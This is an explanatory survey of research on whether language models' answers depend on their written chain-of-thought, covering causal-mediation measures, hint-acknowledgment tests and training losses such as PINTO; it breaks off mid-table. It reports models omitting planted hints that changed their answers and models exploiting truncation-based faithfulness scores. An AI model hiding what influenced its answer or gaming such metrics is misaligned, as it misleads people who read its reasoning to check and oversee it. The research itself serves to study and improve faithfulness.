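# Training language models so that their answers depend on their stated reasoning: counterfactual and causal-mediation objectives

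## Why an answer can ignore the reasoning written before it

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or rationale, before they answer a question. Rationales raise accuracy on many problems, and they also look like explanations. For example, a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model can check the steps written before it. But this check assumes that the steps produced the diagnosis, and often they did not. A model can write a sensible rationale and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Since 2022, researchers have tried to train models so that their answers depend on their rationales.

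Many papers rely on the assumption that a model's stated reasoning reflects its actual computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument would fail if that assumption were false. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

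### Two paths from question to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. The question comes first, then the rationale, then the answer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for each new token draw on every earlier token, so the answer tokens aren't limited to the rationale and can draw on the question directly, just as the rationale's tokens did.

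The question can influence the answer along two paths, and both can operate at once. It can shape the rationale, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, which Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call a shortcut in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured attention at the final answer token of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that 71% went to the question and 29% to the rationale. This shows the direct path in use, but the split itself means little because they used only 15 problems and attention is at best a rough guide to influence.

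A model asked for the square root of 144 may use the memorized fact that 12 × 12 = 144, run a procedure, or match the problem to similar ones in its training data, possibly all at once. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning and the model still answered 12.

The timing of answers also suggests that a model's answer can ignore its written reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) decoded the internal states of nine open models after each reasoning step to estimate whether the model had settled on the correct answer. They then checked whether the written text had also reached that answer. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, the estimate barely changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps with other text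 changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives causal inference its standard definitions for splitting an influence between two paths. One of its examples is discrimination in hiring, where an applicant's sex may affect the decision directly or through qualifications. The direct effect is how the decision changes if the applicant's sex changes but the qualifications stay as they were. The indirect effect is how it changes if the sex stays the same but the qualifications become what they would have been had the applicant been of the other sex. The total effect is how the decision changes when both change together.

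Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, who ran this analysis on twelve language models, put the question in the place of sex, the rationale in the place of qualifications and the model's accuracy in the place of the hiring decision. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The altered question asks about Neptune instead, and each version has its own rationale. Write x₀ and r₀ for the original question and its rationale, x₁ and r₁ for the altered pair, and A(x, r) for accuracy when the model receives question x with rationale r. Then:

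- total effect = A(x₀, r₀) − A(x₁, r₁)
- direct effect = A(x₀, r₀) − A(x₁, r₀)
- indirect effect = A(x₀, r₀) − A(x₀, r₁)

In this hypothetical example, accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct answer to the original question. A model is 90% accurate when given the original question and rationale. Swapping only the rationale lowers accuracy to 60%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. Swapping only the question lowers it to 80%, so the direct effect is 10 points. The model relies more on its rationale than on the question, but it still gets most answers right with the wrong rationale.

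The direct effect of 10 points and the indirect effect of 30 need not add up to the total effect. Pearl proved that they do in linear models, but language models are not linear. Suppose that swapping both the question and the rationale lowers accuracy to 20%. The total effect is then 70 points, 30 more than the sum, because the model could partly fall back on one source when only the other was swapped. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a version that does add up, by measuring the indirect effect after the treatment has already changed. Here that means swapping the question first (90% to 80%, a direct effect of 10 points) and then the rationale (80% to 20%, an indirect effect of 60 points).

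Suppose a model answers correctly whenever either the question or the rationale points to the right answer. Swapping one at a time would show no effect on either path, even though the model needs at least one of them.

### Why training on correct answers leaves the direct path open

Most training methods in this field are variations on a few standard ones. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains the desired output, and training minimizes the supervised loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that output. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes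 several responses to the same question, a scoring rule grades them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.9. When the rationale is swapped for a different one, the first model's probability drops to 0.2 and the second's stays at 0.9. Both models have the same supervised loss on the original example, −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so supervised training doesn't favor the first. Neither does GRPO with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A correct response gets the same reward whether the model used its rationale or went straight from the question to the answer. Outcome rewards therefore don't guarantee that the answer depends on the stated reasoning (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026).

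Some pressure to use the rationale comes from questions that the model cannot answer directly. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct rationales from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, damaged one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, and by their count the model silently bypassed the damage in 94.5% of cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% ended in a wrong answer. Because the two sets had received different kinds of damage, Jia and Mu also tested each kind on the other set, and problem difficulty still explained nearly all of the difference.

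Outcome rewards also don't penalize text that the answer doesn't need. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model of reasoning that, if the reward ignores length, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal, because another attempt can only help. They also cut short the rationales of four reasoning models and forced an answer. Depending on the model and the problem set, between 61% and 93% of the steps, counted from the end, were unnecessary. In six of eight conditions, the median correct rationale needed only its first step. One step was the shortest prefix they tried, so some of those answers may have needed no rationale.

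### Three things that "faithful" can mean

Researchers on this subject usually say they want rationales to be faithful, but they use "faithful" for at least three properties. The first is dependence, which means that the answer changes when the rationale changes and the question stays the same. The second is disclosure, which means that the rationale mentions whatever influenced the answer. The third is that the reasoning is correct.

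Each can occur without the other two. Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. The question could also include a note with a professor's guess at the answer.

- Dependence only: the professor guesses 32, and the rationale omits the guess but claims that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. Change that line to 35 and the model answers 35.
- Disclosure only: the professor guesses 32, and the rationale admits to following the guess, adding that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. Change the figures in the rationale and the model still answers 32, straight from the note.
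- Correctness only: the professor guesses 30, and the rationale omits the guess and correctly adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Put an error into the sum and the model still answers 30, again from the note.

Researchers disagree about which of these faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues want all of them, although they concede that correctness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report it honestly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual rationales, excludes correctness from its definition. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an omission as proof of unfaithfulness. They used mediation analysis to show that a planted hint can change the answer through the rationale even when the rationale never mentions the hint.

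That last result suggests that training for dependence may not reveal everything that influenced an answer. In the first triangle example, the answer does depend on the rationale, but a person reading the rationale can't tell that the professor's guess was involved.

### A survey of sixteen models

The broadest recent evidence on whether answers depend on the stated reasoning is Basu and Chakraborty's survey. They prompted 16 models to think step by step on up to six tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment, school mathematics, sorting news by topic, and answering medical, commonsense and science questions. They deleted one sentence at a time from each rationale, showed the model what was left and asked for the answer again. "Necessity" is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence on its own to test whether it was enough to recover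 the answer.

| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Necessity, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Scores range from 0% for Qwen3.5-122B on sentiment to 92.5% for DeepSeek-R1-70B on mathematics. They depend on the task as well as the model. For example, o4-mini scored 74% or more on five tasks but only 24% on medical questions, all of which it answered correctly.

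Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the high scores. That guess is plausible, but it rests on a questionable grouping of models. They class Grok-4 as not trained this way partly because of how it behaved in the survey, since its developer has not disclosed the training. Nemotron-Ultra, which is also in the group without such training, scored 88.7% on mathematics.

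Deleting one sentence at a time also has limits. If two sentences carry the same information, removing either changes nothing. Two complete routes to the answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore wrong to dismiss redundancy on the grounds that a necessity of 0.1% would imply about 1,000 independent routes, an absurd number for a film review. In an extreme case, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% with a rationale, yet removing a single sentence almost never changed the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) handles redundancy better by testing each step both with the surrounding steps intact and with them damaged. By that measure, over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a later version, wrote on competition mathematics had almost no influence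 on the answer.

Another limit is that the survey's prompt for the final answer repeats the question. Jia and Mu point out that, in tests of this kind, asking in a separate turn lets the model work out the answer afresh, and a low score may partly reflect that. The opposite error is also possible. Barez and colleagues note that a model would rarely write a rationale with a missing step, so its answer may change because the input looks odd rather than because the step mattered.

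Scoring was also a problem on the news task, where the program that extracted answers at first picked up topic words mentioned in passing. Fixing this bug raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. A few of the published results still show the same pattern of low accuracy and high necessity, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task (36% accuracy, 76% necessity), though Basu and Chakraborty say that Gemini really did reach wrong conclusions there. The high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, and the near-zero ones on sentiment, look more reliable. But only four of the 16 models completed all six tasks, so the survey is better evidence that dependence varies enormously than it is a ranking of models.

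## Choosing a measure of dependence

Before training a model to depend on its rationale, a trainer has to choose how to measure that dependence. The most direct measures edit the rationale and check whether the answer changes. Others test a related property, such as whether a second model can reach the answer from the rationale, or whether the rationale mentions a hint that changed the answer. These measures often disagree, and some require a level of access to a company's model that outsiders rarely get.

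| Measure | What it tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering, adding mistakes, counterfactual outcome sensitivity (COS) | Whether cutting or damaging the rationale changes the answer | Text, and a way to make the model answer from an edited rationale |
| Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) | How far the answer's probability moves as the rationale grows | Answer probabilities |
| Sufficiency of reasoning (SR), leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) | Whether the rationale lets a second model reach or predict the answer | Text and a second model |
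| Hint acknowledgment | Whether the rationale mentions a hint that changed the answer | Text and a judge |
| Masked divergence | How the answer's probabilities shift when the answer can't draw on the question, or on the rationale | Control over attention |
| Gradient shares | How sensitive the answer is to the question and to the rationale | Weights |
| Unlearning | Whether erasing a step's content from the model changes the answer | Weights, and the means to retrain them |
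| CoT Mediation Index | Whether the model's internal states at the rationale affect the answer | Internal states |

### Cutting the rationale short

Two tests from 2023 are still in use. In the first, early answering, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cuts each rationale after every sentence and asks for an answer each time, starting with no rationale. If a shortened rationale already gives the final answer, the rest probably didn't matter. The score is the area over the curve that plots the share of unchanged answers against the share of the rationale the model saw, or 1 minus the area under it. *CASE* (2026) also uses this formula. A score of zero means that the model gives its final answer from the start.

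On an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters, the score ranged from 0.44 on algebra word problems to 0.02 on easy school science questions. The score was only weakly related to how much the rationales improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams, rationales raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the score was 0.26, the second highest of eight tasks.

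Early answering records only which answer the model picks, so it misses a fall in that answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.6. CIR, which comes from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, uses the probabilities themselves. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer given the question and the first k tokens of the rationale, and p_T the probability given all T tokens. Then:

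CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It treats each probability as a choice between "this answer" and "any other answer", and measures how far apart the two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits. JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and it can't exceed 1.

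A calculation by hand can count steps instead of tokens. In a four-step rationale, for example, the answer's probability might be 0.1 after each of the first two steps, 0.2 after the third and 0.9 after the fourth.

- Comparing 0.1 with 0.9: the midpoint is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.469, so JS = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.
- Comparing 0.2 with 0.9: the midpoint is 0.55, with an entropy of 0.993. JS = 0.993 − (0.722 + 0.469)/2 = 0.397.
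- Comparing 0.9 with itself gives 0.

CIR is therefore (0.531 + 0.531 + 0.397 + 0)/4, or about 0.36 bits. If the probabilities are instead 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, only the first step contributes (0.004), and CIR is about 0.001. The second model's answer was nearly fixed before it had written most of the rationale.

Both measures give higher scores to rationales that determine the answer late. Suppose a model can't answer a question without a rationale, but the first sentence of its rationale determines the answer and the next nine check it. The answer depends entirely on the first sentence, yet CIR is low because most of the prefixes already include that sentence. A rationale scores high if its decisive step comes at the end, or if it is vague until a last line that states the answer. Models trained on truncation scores have exploited this, and one proposed remedy is to reorder the steps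 instead of cutting them.

### Damaging the rationale

In the second test from 2023, called "adding mistakes", a separate model rewrites one sentence of the rationale to introduce an error. The original model then writes the rest of the rationale and answers. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the inserted error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

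The scores ranged from 0.52 on algebra to 0.07 on easy science. They were somewhat higher than for early answering and ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the edits produced a plausible mistake. The rest probably lower the scores, since a failed edit gives the model no reason to change its answer.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, make more precise edits. They change the logic of a rationale, for example by swapping a plus sign for a minus sign, and look only at questions that the model had answered correctly:

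COS = (correctly answered questions whose answer changes after the edit) / (all correctly answered questions)

A model with standard fine-tuning scored 22.4% on GSM8K, which means it kept its answer in more than three quarters of cases after the edit broke the rationale.

COS counts any change of answer, even if the new answer doesn't follow from the edited text. A model that changed its answer after every edit would score 100%. To catch this, Akter and colleagues also report the share of correct answers that stay the same after harmless edits, such as paraphrases. A high COS means little unless this share is also high. Training on COS with a fixed set of edits creates another problem, because the model can learn to recognize the edits. It could then change its answer whenever it sees an operator that looks altered, without following the reasoning.

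### When the model repairs the error

In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, an edit to the rationale produces the line "20 + 8 = 12". The standard model still gives 12, the correct answer to the question, while the model they trained for sensitivity answers 28. They take this as proof that the second model depends on its rationale, and it probably does. The standard model may not have used the line, or it may have detected that 20 + 8 isn't 12 and identified which part was wrong, but COS treats the two cases identically.

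In any test that inserts errors into the reasoning, the model may notice an error and correct it, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the reasoning. A person who corrects a missing minus sign in a colleague's notes, for example, must have read them. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that editing the text can't settle whether the model uses the reasoning, because the model still has the deleted knowledge in its weights and can rebuild it. On this view, a low score can be a sign of competence, and a trainer who rewards sensitivity to errors is teaching the model to follow them.

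There is also a good case for counting repairs against the model. A silent repair leaves a rationale that doesn't lead to the answer, so a person who checks the steps isn't checking how the model reached it. It also shows that the model can reach the answer without the stated steps, usually by the direct path that this kind of training is supposed to close. In Jia and Mu's GSM8K experiment, the model nearly always bypassed the damage silently. For someone who has only the text, it makes little difference whether the model noticed and corrected the damage or ignored the text.

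Much of this disagreement depends on whether the repair is visible. If the model writes "that should be a minus sign" and continues from there, its answer follows from the rationale as a whole, though not from the damaged line. Lanham and colleagues' procedure allows such corrections, because the model writes the rest of the rationale after the mistake. But the score counts an unchanged answer as independence whether the model corrected the error openly or skipped over it. In tests where the model must answer straight after the damaged text, it can't correct the error openly. Trainers who use these tests should therefore keep the continuations and count open repairs separately.

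Testing also works better on questions that the model can't answer without a rationale, since it is then less able to repair a flawed one. In the 2023 results, measured dependence was highest on the task where the model was right only 28% of the time without a rationale, and lowest on the task where it was already right 96% of the time. Differences in ability also complicate comparisons between models. On seven of the eight tasks, adding a rationale changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most tasks. But if the larger model needed less help, its rationales would have changed fewer answers however well it used them.

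If editing the rationale changes the answer, that is fairly good evidence that the answer depends on the rationale, provided that harmless edits don't change it too. An unchanged answer is weak evidence of independence unless the model clearly couldn't have reached it without the rationale.

### Asking a second model

SR and LAS avoid the repair problem because they leave the rationale's logic intact and give the rationale to another model. For SR, a program deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word in the rationale. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini in the original experiments, then answers twice, once from the question and the cleaned rationale and once from the cleaned rationale alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A low average means the rationales are too vague to follow without the question.

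A high average SR can be misleading. The verifier can fill in missing steps, so an incomplete rationale can still pass. The formula never uses the first model's answer, so SR is 1 even when the verifier twice reaches an answer that the first model didn't give. A rationale that restates the question makes the second condition the same as the first. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* addresses this last problem with a stricter version, SR–, which also removes paraphrases of the question.

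LAS is older. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to know how much an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will answer. Their observer is a second language model, the simulator, which they trained on the first model's outputs. The obvious score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. But an explanation that simply states the answer ("the answer is B") would get a high score. Hase and colleagues therefore divide the explanations into two groups. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. LAS is the average of the gains in the two groups:

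LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. These raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 98%, a gain of 38 points, while the other 100 lower it from 50% to 45%. The overall gain is 33.7 points, but LAS is only (38 − 5)/2 = 16.5 because it gives the small group as much weight as the large one. This weighting can make the score noisy. Estimates from the simulator put leakage at about 97% for human explanations on e-SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so half of the score there depends on about 3% of the data.

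More seriously for a trainer, neither SR nor LAS tests whether the first model used its rationale to choose its answer. In one design that Hase and colleagues compared, the model writes its explanation after choosing an answer. That explanation can't have influenced the answer, but it can still help a simulator predict the answer. These scores show that a rationale is informative, which is useful, but a trainer needs another measure for dependence.

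### Planting a hint

Hint acknowledgment measures disclosure, though researchers often report it as "faithfulness" without qualification. The test asks a multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. It keeps only the cases in which the hint changed the answer to the hinted option:

Hint acknowledgment = (cases whose rationale mentions the hint) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

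*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) gives the best-known figures for how often models acknowledge hints, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Such differences come partly from the scoring. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text is scored. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses that users see.

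A language model can be a poor judge of whether a rationale mentions a hint. The one Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (its recall). Since few rationales mentioned the hint, a judge could reach a high agreement rate by mostly answering "no".

Zaman and Srivastava also have a deeper objection, which is that a rationale can carry a hint's influence without naming the hint. They took rationales that failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the rationale had been mere decoration, the answer should have stayed the same. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one the share reached 60%. They then split the hint's effect into two paths. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the rationales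 that the model writes for each, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions:

- direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)
- indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by inserting the rationale that the hint produced while removing the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. Metadata that gave away the answer worked mostly through the direct path, while a subtler hint, which marked the correct options in the worked examples with black squares, worked mostly through the rationale.

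Their other argument, that the model would often mention the hint if it had more attempts, is weaker. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 samples nearly 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single rationales are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But it doesn't help someone who reads a single rationale that another sample would have mentioned the hint. The other two small models mentioned the professor's opinion at least once less than 50% of the time, and for the other two kinds of hint, extra samples made almost no difference in any of the three models.

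The mediation results show that failing a hint test is poor evidence that the answer ignored the rationale. Hint acknowledgment is still the right measure for a trainer who wants the rationale to reveal outside influences, but not for training or testing dependence.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Planted hints and inserted errors have to be tailored to the task. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task, and started from three properties that a faithful rationale should have. P denotes the prompt, C the rationale and A the answer.

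- Sufficiency: the rationale determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the rationale is known, the prompt adds nothing about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the rationale changes the answer. This is dependence.

A rationale can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it can contain everything needed to reach the answer even if the model answers from the prompt instead. The names used here don't match those in other papers. Despite its name, SR tests completeness, because it measures whether the question adds anything to the rationale.

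For sufficiency, Jia and colleagues measure the entropy of the answer when a separate reference model sees only the rationale. For the other two properties, they offer two kinds of measure. The first uses masks that stop the answer's tokens from attending to part of the text, and compares the answer's probabilities before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions:

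- KL-DE = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), with the prompt masked. A high value suggests a direct path, and so a lack of completeness.
- KL-Nec = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), with the rationale masked. A high value is supposed to indicate necessity.

The second kind of measure uses gradients. For each token t, let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). This size estimates how much a tiny change to the token would affect the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the sum of g_t over all tokens, and Grad-Nec is the rationale's share.

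To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues planted hints in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec separated the two models just as clearly, but incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

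Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec has a bias that makes it unreliable on its own. One possible cause is redundancy, since the hint is in the prompt and a model may still follow it after the mask hides the rationale. Its answer would then barely change, even if the model would normally have used the rationale. But KL-Nec may also have ranked the models correctly. The judges measured disclosure, and KL-Nec is supposed to measure dependence, so Qwen3-8B could have disclosed the hint more while depending less on its rationale. The validation can't distinguish these explanations. It also compares only two models, so a measure with no value would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

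KL-DE can be unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer, because small differences between very lopsided distributions can produce large and erratic values. Jia and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained to repair code, where KL-DE varied strongly with the answer's entropy but in no consistent direction. Reinforcement learning tends to make models certain of their answers, so KL-DE tends to be unreliable on the models a trainer most needs to test.

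They therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures, and also use masks and gradients in training. Gradient shares are sums over tokens, so a rationale's share tends to grow with its length. If every token had the same gradient, a 200-token rationale between a 100-token prompt and a 10-token answer would get a Grad-Nec of 65%, and a 1,000-token rationale would get 90%. A model that learned to write more could appear to depend more on what it writes, so comparisons should control for length. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes, and a model's answer may stay the same under those but change when an entire step is wrong.

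### Erasing a step from the model

If the trouble with editing the text is that the model still knows what the text said, one solution is to make the model forget it. Tutek and colleagues split a rationale into sentences and, for each one, trained a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. This is called unlearning. They then asked the altered copy for an answer without any rationale. They report two scores:

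- The hard score is 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft score for a step is the original answer's probability before unlearning that step, minus its probability afterward.

Unlearning could change an answer by damaging the whole model, so they also checked the model's answers to other questions. On average, between 94.8% and 99.5% of these stayed the same, and accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, unlearning changed the answer to more questions than adding mistakes did. For Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, unlearning changed 71% of answers and adding mistakes changed 48%. For Phi-3 on the same questions, however, the shares were 22% and 50%.

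Tutek and colleagues regard the hard score as a lower bound. If the answer doesn't change, the rationale may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had a second valid line of reasoning. They found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly the unlearning worked and how often the answer changed, and read it as a sign that the rationales are generally faithful. The correlation also means that the score depends heavily on how thoroughly the unlearning worked, so two models are comparable only if it worked equally well on both.

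A more basic problem for training dependence is that the altered model answers without a rationale, so the test never shows whether it would have used one. A model that always answers straight from the question can get a perfect score if its rationale describes the knowledge it used. The test also applies only to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale, and it may never have needed a rationale for those. It measures whether the text matches what the model knows and uses, which is arguably closer to what most people mean by a faithful explanation but isn't dependence. It's also far too slow to serve as a reward during training, because each reasoning step needs its own round of unlearning.

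### Tracing the answer through the model's internal states

Activation patching tests the path through the rationale without retraining the model or changing a word of the text. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. Patching replaces some of these states with states from a different run. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model once with a rationale and once without. At one layer, they overwrite the states at the rationale's tokens with states from the run without it, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. They then do the same to an equal number of random tokens outside the rationale, as a control. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for that layer is:

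CMI = (rationale drop − control drop) / (rationale drop + control drop)

CMI is set to zero if it is negative or if both drops are negligible. If patching the rationale lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2, CMI is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

On the first 20 questions of StrategyQA, the score averaged over layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for Phi-mini-MoE. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 scored only 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning. Scores varied even more between individual questions. On 20 school math problems, a single model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.87, and five were exactly zero.

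A score near zero doesn't show that the model bypassed the rationale. An early layer may copy what matters from the rationale to other positions. Patching the rationale's tokens in later layers then has no effect, and these zeros pull down the average. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this. The control can also hide an effect. If the rationale and the question matter equally, the two drops cancel and CMI is zero, however large the drops are.

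The experiment is also weak, and I would not rank models by its results. The rationales came from the datasets, so the results show how models process supplied reasoning, which may differ from how they use their own. The published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are also identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

For now, CMI is more useful as a cross-check on a model that already scores well on the text-based tests. If the model's answers depend on its rationale, patching the rationale's states in the early layers should disturb the answers far more than patching those of random tokens.

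## Supervised losses that make the answer react to a damaged rationale

A direct way to train a model's answer to depend on its rationale is to damage the rationale during fine-tuning and add a loss term that rewards the right reaction. The right reaction is hard to define. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trains the model to keep its answer but become less certain of it. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the rationale with one that argues for a wrong answer and trains the model to give that answer. Counterfactual sensitivity regularization (CSR), from Akter and colleagues, rewards any change in the answer. Each choice leaves the model a different way to reach a low loss without relying on its rationale.

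### The same answer with less confidence

PINTO uses two models. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, writes the rationales from a prompt with seven worked examples. T5-base, with 220 million parameters, reads the rationales and chooses an answer. Training changes only T5-base.

The large model writes a separate rationale for every answer choice, without being told which one is correct. One worked example asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and supports "blotter" by noting that blotting paper absorbs ink well. For a new question like this, the model would also have to write rationales for "shirt pocket" and "desk drawer". A single rationale would usually reveal the answer it supported, and the small model would only have to repeat it. With one rationale per choice, the small model has to judge which is most convincing. This works only if the large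 model has difficulty producing true statements that support a wrong choice, which Wang and colleagues assume.

The small model scores each choice by the average log-probability it assigns to the choice's tokens, given the question, the list of choices and the rationale for that choice. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the choices.

Training uses every question twice. The first pass has intact rationales and the ordinary supervised loss. The second pass damages the rationales in one of two ways, which a random draw selects for each batch:

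- Masking stops the small model from attending to the rationales at all. This simulates a model that ignores them.
- Replacement swaps 30% of the rationales' tokens for random ones from the whole vocabulary. This simulates a model that misreads them.

The second pass also softens the target, a technique called label smoothing. Ordinary training has a target probability of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Smoothing mixes this with an even spread over all n choices, in a proportion ε between 0 and 1:

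- target for the right answer = (1 − ε) + ε/n
- target for each wrong answer = ε/n

For example, with five choices and ε = 0.5, the target is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for the right answer and 0.1 for each wrong answer. The right answer has the highest target for any ε below 1, so the model never learns to switch answers.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets, so training can raise or lower the probability of the right answer. If the model gives that answer 0.9 without a rationale, training lowers it toward 0.6, and if the model gives it 0.3, training raises it toward 0.6. PINTO's masked batches therefore limit how confident the small model can be when it answers from the question alone, but they also train it to answer that way.

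PINTO still does well on the measures Wang and colleagues chose. They tested it on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and QASC (the last two require combining facts), and compared it with the same two-model setup without the second pass. The table gives accuracy in percent, then LAS.

| Dataset | Choices | No rationales (accuracy only) | Ordinary training | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
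| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 58.7 | 59.5 / 18.8 | 61.7 / 24.2 |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 58.1 | 57.1 / 1.5 | 60.9 / 3.4 |
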